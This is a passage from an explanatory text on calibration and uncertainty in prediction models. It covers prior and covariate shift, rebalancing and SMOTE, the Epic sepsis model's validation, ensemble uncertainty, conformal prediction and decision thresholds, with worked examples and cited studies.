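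To correct for covariate shift, developers can give more weight to old labelled cases of kinds that are more common in the new population. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes a method that trains a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones and derives the weights from its output. If a kind of case is twice as common in the new population as in the old data, each old case of that kind counts twice. Weighting can't help with kinds of case that the old data didn't contain.

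In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) choose between the two models of change by asking what causes what. A disease causes symptoms and test results, so if it becomes more common, patients who have it should look much the same as before, which fits prior shift. The prior-shift assumption is less natural when the inputs help determine a later outcome, as risk factors do for a future heart attack. The formula therefore suits diagnosis better than long-range prediction.

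Unlabelled data cannot always show which kind of change happened. Suppose nobody recorded the rain in the wetter town, and only the forecasts are available: 0.05 on 305 days, 0.20 on 285, 0.40 on 240 and 0.80 on 170. Prior shift explains these counts exactly, with rain on 468 days. Covariate shift explains them equally well. In that case the town has more days with wet-looking conditions, Model A's forecasts are all still right, and it rained on about 304 days. A forecast of 0.80 should become 0.92 under prior shift but stay at 0.80 under covariate shift.

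Model A originally forecast 0.20 on 25% of rainy days and 32% of dry days, so under prior shift it would forecast 0.20 on between 25% and 32% of all days. A record with that forecast on 60% of days would therefore rule out prior shift. No unlabelled record can rule out covariate shift, which allows any mix of the old inputs. In the town, knowing whether it rained on the 170 days with a forecast of 0.80 would distinguish the two explanations, because it would have rained on 156 of them under prior shift and on about 136 under covariate shift.

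Researchers can disagree about which kind of shift has occurred even when they know how the data arose. Moreo discusses a method for models trained on nearly equal numbers of each class and then used where a few classes dominate. The method's developers call this change covariate shift, but Moreo considers it prior shift because only the proportions of the classes have changed.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

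The formula requires the new base rate, which users often don't know. If they can assume prior shift, they can estimate the rate without new labels.

One method counts flags and corrects for the errors. If a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, then under prior shift both rates stay the same. The share of cases it flags, q, is therefore 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), which gives

π = (q − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1)

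If the model flags 18% of the new cases, the estimated base rate is 10%.

Saerens and colleagues proposed another method in 2002, which uses the probabilities themselves. It is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique that alternates between estimating unknown labels and updating the quantity of interest. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, set out its steps:

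1. Start with the old base rate as the guess.
2. Correct every new case's probability with the prior-shift formula, using the current guess as the new base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities and use the result as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the wetter town, the starting guess is 0.24, so the first correction changes nothing, and Model A's forecasts average 0.304. Correcting the original forecasts for a base rate of 0.304 gives an average of 0.353. The next guesses are 0.389 and 0.413, and the procedure eventually settles at 0.468, the true frequency of rain, without using any record of the weather there.

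That result depends on Model A's calibration. With Model B's overly extreme forecasts for the same 1,000 days, the procedure settles at about 0.40. Zhang and colleagues note that, with several classes, EM needs correct probabilities for all of them, not just for the top answer. Developers should therefore recalibrate a model on the old population before using this method on a new one.

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative with fewer requirements. Their method counts the model's answers for the cases where it is most confident, then works through the less certain ones, updating its estimate of the base rate after each. It was more accurate than EM on standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs. But it assumes that the model is highly confident about most cases and nearly always right about those, so it is poorly suited to a disease-risk model that gives nearly everyone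 a probability between 1% and 10%.

All these methods return an estimate even when their assumption is false. If the change in the town were covariate shift, EM would still converge to 0.468, although it had rained on only about 30% of the days. The corrected forecasts would be worse than the originals.

### Rebalanced training data

Developers often create a prior shift on purpose. When an event is rare, a model can make few errors by almost never predicting it, so developers change the training data until half the cases have the event. Random undersampling discards cases without the event, and random oversampling repeats cases with it. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial cases between existing ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen et al., 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, more than 34,000 works cited the 2002 paper that introduced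 SMOTE.

If the event is still rare where people use the model, the model's probabilities will be too high, and the formula predicts by how much. Multiplying the odds by a number adds the number's logarithm to the log-odds. If 4% of people have a disease and the training data are balanced, the correction should add ln(0.04/0.96), or about −3.18, to every log-odds. The calibration intercept, which measures the shift a model needs, should therefore be close to that value.

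In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without rebalancing. One dataset came from an American health survey in which 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. The table shows the results for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Training data | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
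|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 | −0.20 | 0.96 |
| Undersampled | 0.83 | 0.184 | −3.42 | 0.82 |
| Oversampled | 0.83 | 0.162 | −3.27 | 0.87 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 | −1.81 | 0.82 |

With random undersampling or oversampling, the intercept moved by almost exactly the predicted amount. The model ranked people as well as before, but its uncorrected probabilities became far less accurate than a constant prediction of 4% for everyone, which would have a Brier score of 0.038 compared with the model's 0.184 (lower is better).

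Across all the datasets, rebalancing never improved the median AUROC and changed it by at most 0.01, while the median Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The one clear gain in ranking was for low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. The comparison for cardiovascular death is uninformative because that model already had an intercept of −3.30 before any rebalancing, as if it too had been trained on balanced data.

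In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested two kinds of tree ensemble on five public datasets. On the most imbalanced dataset, where only 34 of 2,417 cases had the event, undersampling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.008 to 0.395, while SMOTE raised it only to 0.019. Undersampling also raised the average F1, a common score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 0.530 to 0.555 across all five datasets, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have concluded that undersampling helped.

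Liu attributes most of the extreme error to the size of the training set, because undersampling left only about 50 cases. As a check, Liu trained a model on a balanced random sample of the same size and got an ECE of 0.397. But because that sample was also balanced, the test can't separate the effect of having few cases from the effect of the wrong base rate. A sample of 50 cases with the original base rate would have been more informative. The wrong base rate alone could produce an error this large, since a model that learned nothing from balanced data and gave every case 0.5 would have an ECE of about 0.49.

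Intharah and colleagues cite some support for rebalancing from a benchmark of 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. But the benchmark didn't include strong ensembles, and in their own tests with random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE made no significant difference to the AUROC. It mostly improved measures that depend on the decision threshold, which developers can also improve by lowering the threshold of a model trained on the original data. None of the 71 empirical studies of rebalancing in the survey reported a measure of calibration.

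### Can recalibration repair the damage?

Liu's results suggest that recalibration is enough. After SMOTE, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.061 to 0.021, which was lower than the 0.052 for models trained on the original data. But Liu didn't recalibrate those models, so the comparison doesn't show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone. Liu also didn't test recalibration after undersampling, which had done the most harm.

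Intharah and colleagues report that in simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025), models trained without rebalancing were always calibrated as well as or better than rebalanced models, and recalibration could not always correct the rebalanced ones. Andersen and colleagues did not test recalibration, but they suspect that the damage from SMOTE may be hard to correct.

These findings are compatible because rebalancing can damage both a model's calibration and its ranking of cases. Recalibration can correct probabilities that are too high or too extreme, but it cannot restore the ranking. In the diabetes data, SMOTE reduced the AUROC of AutoGluon, a tool that combines several models, from 0.84 to 0.73, and Platt scaling would not reverse that loss.

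The prior-shift formula is an easier correction because it needs no new labelled cases. It suits random undersampling, which leaves the distribution of cases within each class unchanged. Random oversampling also leaves it unchanged, but a flexible model can memorize the repeated cases instead of raising its probabilities for everyone. In Andersen and colleagues' data on deaths in intensive care, the formula predicts an intercept of −3.03. Undersampling gave −3.16, but oversampling gave −0.91.

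The formula fails for SMOTE because SMOTE also changes what cases with the event look like. The method picks such a case, x, and one of its five nearest neighbors that also have the event, x′, and creates a new case at a random point between them:

new case = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

SMOTE might create an artificial patient aged 55 from two real patients aged 50 and 60. For other inputs, it can create impossible cases, such as a patient halfway between two blood types. Intharah and colleagues cite proofs that SMOTE's artificial cases do not, in general, follow the same distribution as the real ones.

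Liu applied the formula to gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE, and their average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. One reason the formula failed may be that it corrects too much. In the diabetes table, SMOTE produced an intercept of −1.81, so the full correction of −3.18 would make the probabilities too low.

Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data where possible and choosing a threshold that gives the desired sensitivity. This is the better default for anyone who needs probabilities, because it avoids an error that later steps may not fully correct.

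### The Epic sepsis model

A model in use can face several of these changes at once. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

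Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which also says the model caught only 33% of the sepsis cases at the alert threshold used. The model still raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients, so only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. MedCity News (2021) misread the AUROC as meaning that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time.

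A different base rate could not have caused this drop, because prior shift leaves the AUROC unchanged. Part of the gap came from a different definition of the event. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection.

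In later tests, the model's performance depended heavily on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. TechTarget summarizes a review of studies up to August 2025 that found an average AUROC of 0.65.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model first (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The table shows the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and how often patients who reached that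 score had sepsis.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score for 60% sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version was better than the original at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

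Scores still mean different things at different hospitals. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The base rate does not explain the differences. At 60% sensitivity, the likelihood ratio of an alert was about 3.5 at Michigan and 15 at MetroHealth. With Michigan's ratio and its own low sepsis rate, MetroHealth would have a PPV of 6% instead of 20%. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in the hospital, and that large specialist hospitals have more complex patients.

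Even training the model entirely on local data does not turn its score into a probability. The Mass General Brigham hospitals trained it on about 250,000 of their own patient encounters, then ran it on 198,494 later ones without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Among patients whose score reached 9, 11.4% had sepsis by the definition used in training.

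Dutta and colleagues repeated the test with two other official definitions of sepsis. The base rate was 2.9% by the training definition, 2.0% by one used for public health surveillance and 1.2% by one used for hospital quality reports. The ECE, which is the average gap between score and observed frequency, was 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 respectively. It was larger than the base rate under all three definitions, even though the AUROCs were between 0.85 and 0.94.

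### Checking a model locally

Users can test a model's probabilities on their own population before relying on them. They need a sample of consecutive cases, with the model's prediction and the outcome for each. A sample chosen to contain many events would recreate the problem, because its base rate would differ from the population's.

The first check is to compare the average prediction with the observed event rate. If they differ, the simplest repair is intercept-only recalibration, which adds the calibration intercept to the log-odds of every prediction. In the wetter town, the intercept is 1.02, which multiplies the odds by 2.79, the same factor the prior-shift formula gives. But here the intercept is estimated from labelled cases, so the average recalibrated prediction will match the event rate in that sample whatever kind of shift occurred.

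For a rare event, the standard error of the intercept is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. The upper limit of the 95% interval for the odds is about 1.5 times the estimate with 25 events and about 1.2 times with 100. At a base rate of 3%, collecting 100 events takes about 3,300 cases. The usual minimum for a full calibration curve is 200 events.

Recalibrating only the intercept doesn't correct predictions that are too extreme or too moderate. The heart disease model tested in Innsbruck, for example, made predictions that were too extreme. With enough events, users can fit Platt scaling, which also corrects the slope. If the model ranks people poorly, as the first Epic model did at Michigan, they need to retrain it or use a different one.

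The check also has to continue after the model goes into use. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC every week for almost six months and found no drift. A steady AUROC suggests that the model still ranks cases as well as before, but it would not reveal a change in the base rate. To detect such a change, users can add up each month's predicted probabilities and compare the total with the number of events. If the probabilities add up to 30, chance alone will usually produce between 19 and 41 events, so a month with 45 deserves investigation.

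Some outcomes, such as the cancers that Allix5 predicts, take years to appear. Until then, users can watch for changes in the distribution of predictions, which would show that the population has changed but not which remedy is needed. When outcomes appear quickly, the model may affect them. Wong and colleagues warn that sepsis alerts may prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Their study defines sepsis partly by those orders, so the alerts could make the model look more accurate than it is.

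## Does a 50% prediction mean that the outcome is random or that the model does not know?

A local check can show that a hospital's predictions of 50% come true half the time, but it can't show why a particular patient got 50%. Suppose a hospital uses a group of five models, called an ensemble, to estimate the chance that an infection will come back after treatment. Developers trained each model on a different random sample of the same records, and doctors see the average of the five predictions. For a patient named Nora, all five models give 0.50. For Omar, they give 0.02, 0.02, 0.50, 0.98 and 0.98, which also average 0.50, so the doctors see the same number for both patients.

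If the models are right about Nora, infections come back in half of the patients with the same inputs as hers. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from variation in the outcome itself. For Omar, four of the five models give nearly certain but contradictory predictions, so the records are not enough to determine the right probability. Uncertainty from this lack of knowledge is called epistemic. Such disagreement can also occur in practice, as in the ovarian tumor study, where one patient's predictions covered almost the whole scale.

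### Measuring the two kinds

Researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. For an ensemble, the standard method splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

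The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we learned which model was right. The disagreement, called mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much we would learn about the outcome by finding out which model was right.

For Omar, H(0.02) and H(0.98) are both 0.14, and H(0.50) is 1, so the average entropy is (4 × 0.14 + 1) / 5 = 0.31.

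| Patient | Five predictions | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Omar | 0.02, 0.02, 0.50, 0.98, 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for three tasks: choosing which cases to label next, deciding when to withhold an answer, and detecting inputs unlike the training data. Some researchers use variance instead of entropy, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) does. Omar's total variance of 0.25 is the sum of the average variance within the models, 0.07, and the variance from disagreement between them, 0.18.

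### Can anyone really separate them?

Researchers don't agree on what aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) imagine a learner that has ruled out every probability for an event except 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if measured by how much the remaining models disagree. But other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many models still fit the data, which makes it close to zero here because only two are left.

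Researchers also disagree about what "aleatoric" means. If developers fit a straight line to a curved relationship, some error will remain however much data they collect. Some researchers therefore call this error aleatoric, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it.

Measurements of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty overlap too. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of many methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, meaning they ranked cases in almost the same order. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a task that epistemic estimates are supposed to handle.

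Part of this overlap comes from the arithmetic. Suppose four of five models give a probability of 0 and the fifth gives 0.05. The average entropy is 0.057 bits and the disagreement is 0.024, so most of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric even though only one model is unsure. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, proved that for yes-or-no events no other five predictions with the same total have a lower average entropy. With N models, average entropy and disagreement constrain each other in this way when the average entropy is at most 1/N bits, or 0.2 bits for five models. In their experiments with image classifiers, the share of uncertainty due to disagreement fell to about 20% in the largest networks, but adding models to the ensemble raised it.

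A more serious problem is that models can agree because they all lack the same information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example that we adapt here to two hospitals. At North Hospital, each patient's outcome is like a fair coin toss. At South Hospital, all patients have the same outcome, but nobody outside knows whether it is good or bad. All the available records come from North. Developers train several models on many such pairs of hospitals, and in half of the pairs the outcome at South is good. Each model learns to predict 0.50 for a patient at South, so the disagreement between models is zero, as it is for Nora.

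But this uncertainty is entirely epistemic, because anyone who knew South Hospital would have none. A single record from South would remove it, but more records from North would not reduce it. The predictions are also perfectly calibrated over many pairs of hospitals, so no calibration test would reveal the problem.

Young tested a version in which 90% of the outcomes at South are the same. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout, but the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. When networks are trained only once, on a single dataset, their disagreement can instead be far too large. Young shows this in a simple linear model, where the disagreement depends on how widely the developers spread the random starting values.

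Disagreement is still useful in practice. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) accepts that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated, but defends the measure because it has worked for choosing which cases to label and for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. That is a good reason to use it for a task on which someone has tested it, but not to tell Omar that 69% of his uncertainty is due to ignorance. Strong disagreement is a warning, but agreement doesn't prove that the outcome is random.

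### Why a model can be 99% confident about something it has never seen

A model can predict 0.99 rather than 0.50 for an input unlike anything in its training data, because the formulas that produce its probabilities don't measure how similar an input is to that data.

Suppose a model has one input, x, and its raw score is 1.5x. In the training data, x was always between −2 and 2. At x = 2 the score is 3, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.95. At x = 10, far outside that range, the score is 15 and the probability is 0.9999997. The model is therefore more confident at x = 10, where it has never been tested, than at any input in its training data.

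Many neural networks behave similarly. Their basic units, called ReLUs, pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0, so the network is made up of linear functions, each covering one region of inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that if we keep multiplying an input by larger numbers, the network eventually follows a single linear function. The gap between the highest score and the others then usually keeps growing, so the top softmax probability approaches 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that this happens in almost every direction under a mild condition. The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

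Softmax also has to divide a total probability of 1 among the classes the model was trained on. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, tested a model that classifies photographs as hives, shingles or cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection. It classified 96 of 100 images from a new hospital correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. But the researchers had selected only patients with one of those three diagnoses. For a patient with eczema, the model would still have to divide all the probability among those three, and the test can't show how confident it would be in such cases.

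In *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026) trained a network to classify plant diseases from photographs of single leaves against plain backgrounds, then tested it on photographs from fields and the internet.

| Test photographs | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backgrounds | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.002 |
| Field and internet | 32.1% | 79.8% | 0.477 |

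The network misclassified one corn leaf with a confidence of 0.9999998. The researchers also showed it 490 photographs of plants and diseases outside its 21 classes, so every answer had to be wrong. Even after recalibration, its confidence was at least 0.70 for more than half of them.

The model's excellent calibration on plain backgrounds did not prevent this, because that test contained no unfamiliar inputs. Even if it had contained a few, they would barely have changed the ECE, since a large error has little effect on it when few cases are affected.

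Recalibrating on familiar data doesn't solve the problem either. Temperature scaling on the plain photographs reduced the ECE in the field only from 0.477 to 0.440. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) recalibrated two chest X-ray networks, each for two conditions, on 202 images from one hospital system and tested them on images from another. The average confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases, for example from 0.72 to 0.76. This was inevitable because the fitted temperatures were all below 1, which raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. A more informative result is that the ECE at the new hospitals barely changed, so the extra confidence brought no benefit.

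Ensembles helped with calibration but did not reliably detect unfamiliar classes. Xiang and colleagues built an ensemble of five networks and recalibrated it on 199 labelled field photographs. This cut the expected calibration error from 0.476 to 0.063, but accuracy was only 31%. The networks disagreed slightly less about classes they had never seen (0.0184) than about known ones (0.0205). All five had started from the same trained network, so more independent models might have disagreed more. The members of a second ensemble shared everything except their final layer, yet they disagreed roughly twice as much on unknown classes as on known ones.

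### When the difference changes a decision

For a single choice with fixed payoffs, the difference between Nora and Omar doesn't matter. Suppose a longer course of antibiotics is worth 10 points if the infection would otherwise have come back and −4 points if it would not. At a probability of 0.50, treatment has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 points, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

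For Omar, the five models imply expected payoffs of −3.72, −3.72, 3, 9.72 and 9.72 points. If we consider each model equally likely to be right, the average is also 3, because the expected payoff is a linear function of the probability. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows more generally that someone who wants the highest average payoff needs only the probabilities of the outcomes given what they have observed.

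The disagreement matters if the doctor can learn more before deciding. Suppose further research could show which of the five models is right. It would be worthless for Nora, because all five give her the same probability and her treatment would not change. For Omar, the doctor would skip the antibiotics if the research showed that one of the models that give 0.02 is right. The expected payoff would rise from 3 points to (0 + 0 + 3 + 9.72 + 9.72) / 5 = 4.49 points, so the research would be worth up to 1.49 points.

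Now suppose a perfect test for leftover bacteria reveals whether the infection will come back. The doctor could then treat only when treatment is needed, for an average of 5 points. The test is worth 2 points for both Omar and Nora, even though Nora's uncertainty is supposedly irreducible. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives the usual rule that further data will not help if the uncertainty is mainly aleatoric. This rule holds for more records with the same inputs, but a new measurement can still help.

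*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) avoids this confusion by starting with the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong. It defines the reducible part of the uncertainty as the amount we expect particular new data to remove. This is more useful than asking whether uncertainty is reducible in general, because a doctor can compare the benefit of a specific test with its price.

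The same reasoning applies to withholding an answer or handing a case to a person, which Simeone treats as additional actions with their own payoffs. If the models are right about Nora, a specialist who sees only the same inputs can't improve on 0.50. A specialist might know which model to trust about Omar, so his case is the better one to hand over. But withholding answers or handing over cases based on the model's uncertainty works only if the model is less certain where it is more often wrong. When the plant ensemble withheld roughly the least certain fifth of its answers on field photographs, 66% of the remaining answers were wrong, compared with 69% of all its answers.

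Some people care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average payoff. Simeone shows that someone who wants the best payoff they can count on with 90% probability can use a prediction set, a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with at least 90% probability. They choose the action whose lowest payoff across the outcomes in the set is highest.

### Split conformal prediction

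Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into prediction sets, with a guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. The split version works as follows:

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training, say n = 99 of them.
2. Give each of these cases a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means that the model considered the truth unlikely.
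3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α, say 10%. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th score. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score would be at most q, which means every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.80, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.665 for "cat", 0.245 for "dog" and 0.090 for "fox", the prediction set is then {cat, dog}.

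The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 90%. If the new case comes from the same population as the 99 held-out cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when we sort all the scores together. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true label. A poor model still satisfies the guarantee, but its sets are larger and less useful.

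The argument holds only if the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Field photographs are not exchangeable with photographs on plain backgrounds, so a threshold set on the plain ones comes with no guarantee in the field. If the procedure uses the average prediction, the set also does not distinguish Nora from Omar, because both have an average of 0.50.

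### Who the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over everyone. Simeone notes that this is weaker than coverage for each observation. Suppose the prediction sets contain the truth for 95% of the people in a group of 900 but for only 45% of those in a group of 100. They contain it for 855 + 45 = 900 of the 1,000 people, which satisfies the guarantee. Someone in the smaller group who took "90% coverage" to describe people like them would be badly misled.

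The people left out may be the very ones whom the model is supposed to find. If a share π of people have the event, the sets could make all their errors on those people. The guarantee then ensures coverage of only

1 − α/π

among people with the event, or 0 if this is negative. With an error rate of 10% and a base rate of 22.8%, it ensures only 56%. If the base rate is 10% or lower, it ensures nothing.

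In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts death within two years from the clinical data of patients with lung cancer. Its training data came from 420 patients, 59.8% of whom died within two years. The researchers applied the model to 123 patients from another collection, where the two-year death rate was 22.8%.

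In the audit, the system released a patient without human review if the prediction set contained only "survives", flagged the patient for urgent review if it contained only "dies", and deferred the case to a person if it contained both outcomes or neither. The researchers used 31 patients to correct the model for the new base rate, another 31 to find the conformal threshold, and the other 61 to test the result. They repeated this with 200 random splits of the same patients and aimed for 90% coverage.

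| Method | Patients sent to human review | Patients who died that the system had released | Death rate among released patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no base-rate correction | 100% | 0% | None released |
| One threshold, with correction | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| Separate threshold for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |

The correction cut the share of patients needing review by more than half, while overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But coverage among the patients who died fell from 100% to 61%, and the system released the other 39% without review.

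The conformal guarantee still held after the base rate changed, because the threshold came from patients in the new population. Most of those patients survived, so survivors' scores largely determined the threshold. A hospital that monitored only coverage and workload would have seen no problem.

Setting a separate threshold for each outcome gives a guarantee for the patients who die as well as for those who survive. But at an error rate of 10%, this method needs at least nine deaths among the patients used to set the threshold, and a group of 31 patients included only about seven on average. With fewer than nine, the procedure must include "dies" in every set, so it can't release anyone. When Li and colleagues used 55 patients to set the thresholds, the group nearly always included enough deaths, but the system still sent 84.5% of patients to review and released 6.7% of those who died.

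This was a small retrospective study, and the 200 splits reused the same 123 patients, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The correction also did not always cause the errors. A second model, which used features of the patients' scans, released about 41% of the patients who died, whether or not the correction was applied. The two models ranked patients poorly, with AUROCs of only 0.69 and 0.62, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

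## When does a predicted probability justify an action?

A hospital that sends patients home when their predicted risk is low has to decide what counts as low. The predicted risks alone don't determine the right threshold, because it also depends on how harmful it is to send home a patient who needed care and to keep one who didn't.

### Deriving the threshold

Let C be the cost of acting needlessly, and let B be the benefit of acting when the event comes, compared with not acting. If the event has probability p, acting has an expected gain of

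pB − (1 − p)C

over doing nothing. This is positive when p / (1 − p) is greater than C / B, so the rule is to act when

p > C / (C + B)

At exactly this value, both choices are equally good.

Gopalan and Hu use the example of an umbrella, where carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and being without it in the rain has a loss of 0.9. The threshold for taking it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, so a 20% chance of rain justifies taking the umbrella, even though the day will probably stay dry. The table shows the results of following Model A, the calibrated rain model, for its 1,000 days.

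| Rule | Dry days with umbrella | Rainy days without | Total loss | Days with the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 760 | 0 | 76 | 24% |
| Carry at 0.1 or above | 380 | 20 | 56 | 60% |
| Carry at 0.5 or above | 20 | 160 | 146 | 82% |
| Never carry | 0 | 240 | 216 | 76% |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the right choice most often, but it leads to more than twice the loss of a threshold of 0.1. It is the best threshold only when C equals B. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain that judging a model by its accuracy also assumes both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, this would mean treating wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as wrongful release. Yet accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three machine-learning conferences whose 2024 papers they reviewed.

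In medicine, harm can follow correct decisions as well as wrong ones. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) work through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. They suppose that death or severe illness follows 95% of missed cancers, 15% of treated cancers and 5% of needless operations. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and C is 5, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. In their data, 41% of tumors were malignant. The last column below combines these harms with the model's measured sensitivity and specificity.

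| Operate if the risk is at least | Sensitivity | Specificity | Deaths or severe illnesses per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (everyone) | 100% | 0% | 91 |
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 80 |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 80 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 105 |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 143 |

Analysts often choose the threshold that produces the fewest misclassifications, which here is 31%. That threshold leads to more harm than operating on everyone. Thresholds of 6% and 10% are equally good, so a rough estimate of the harms can be enough to choose a threshold.

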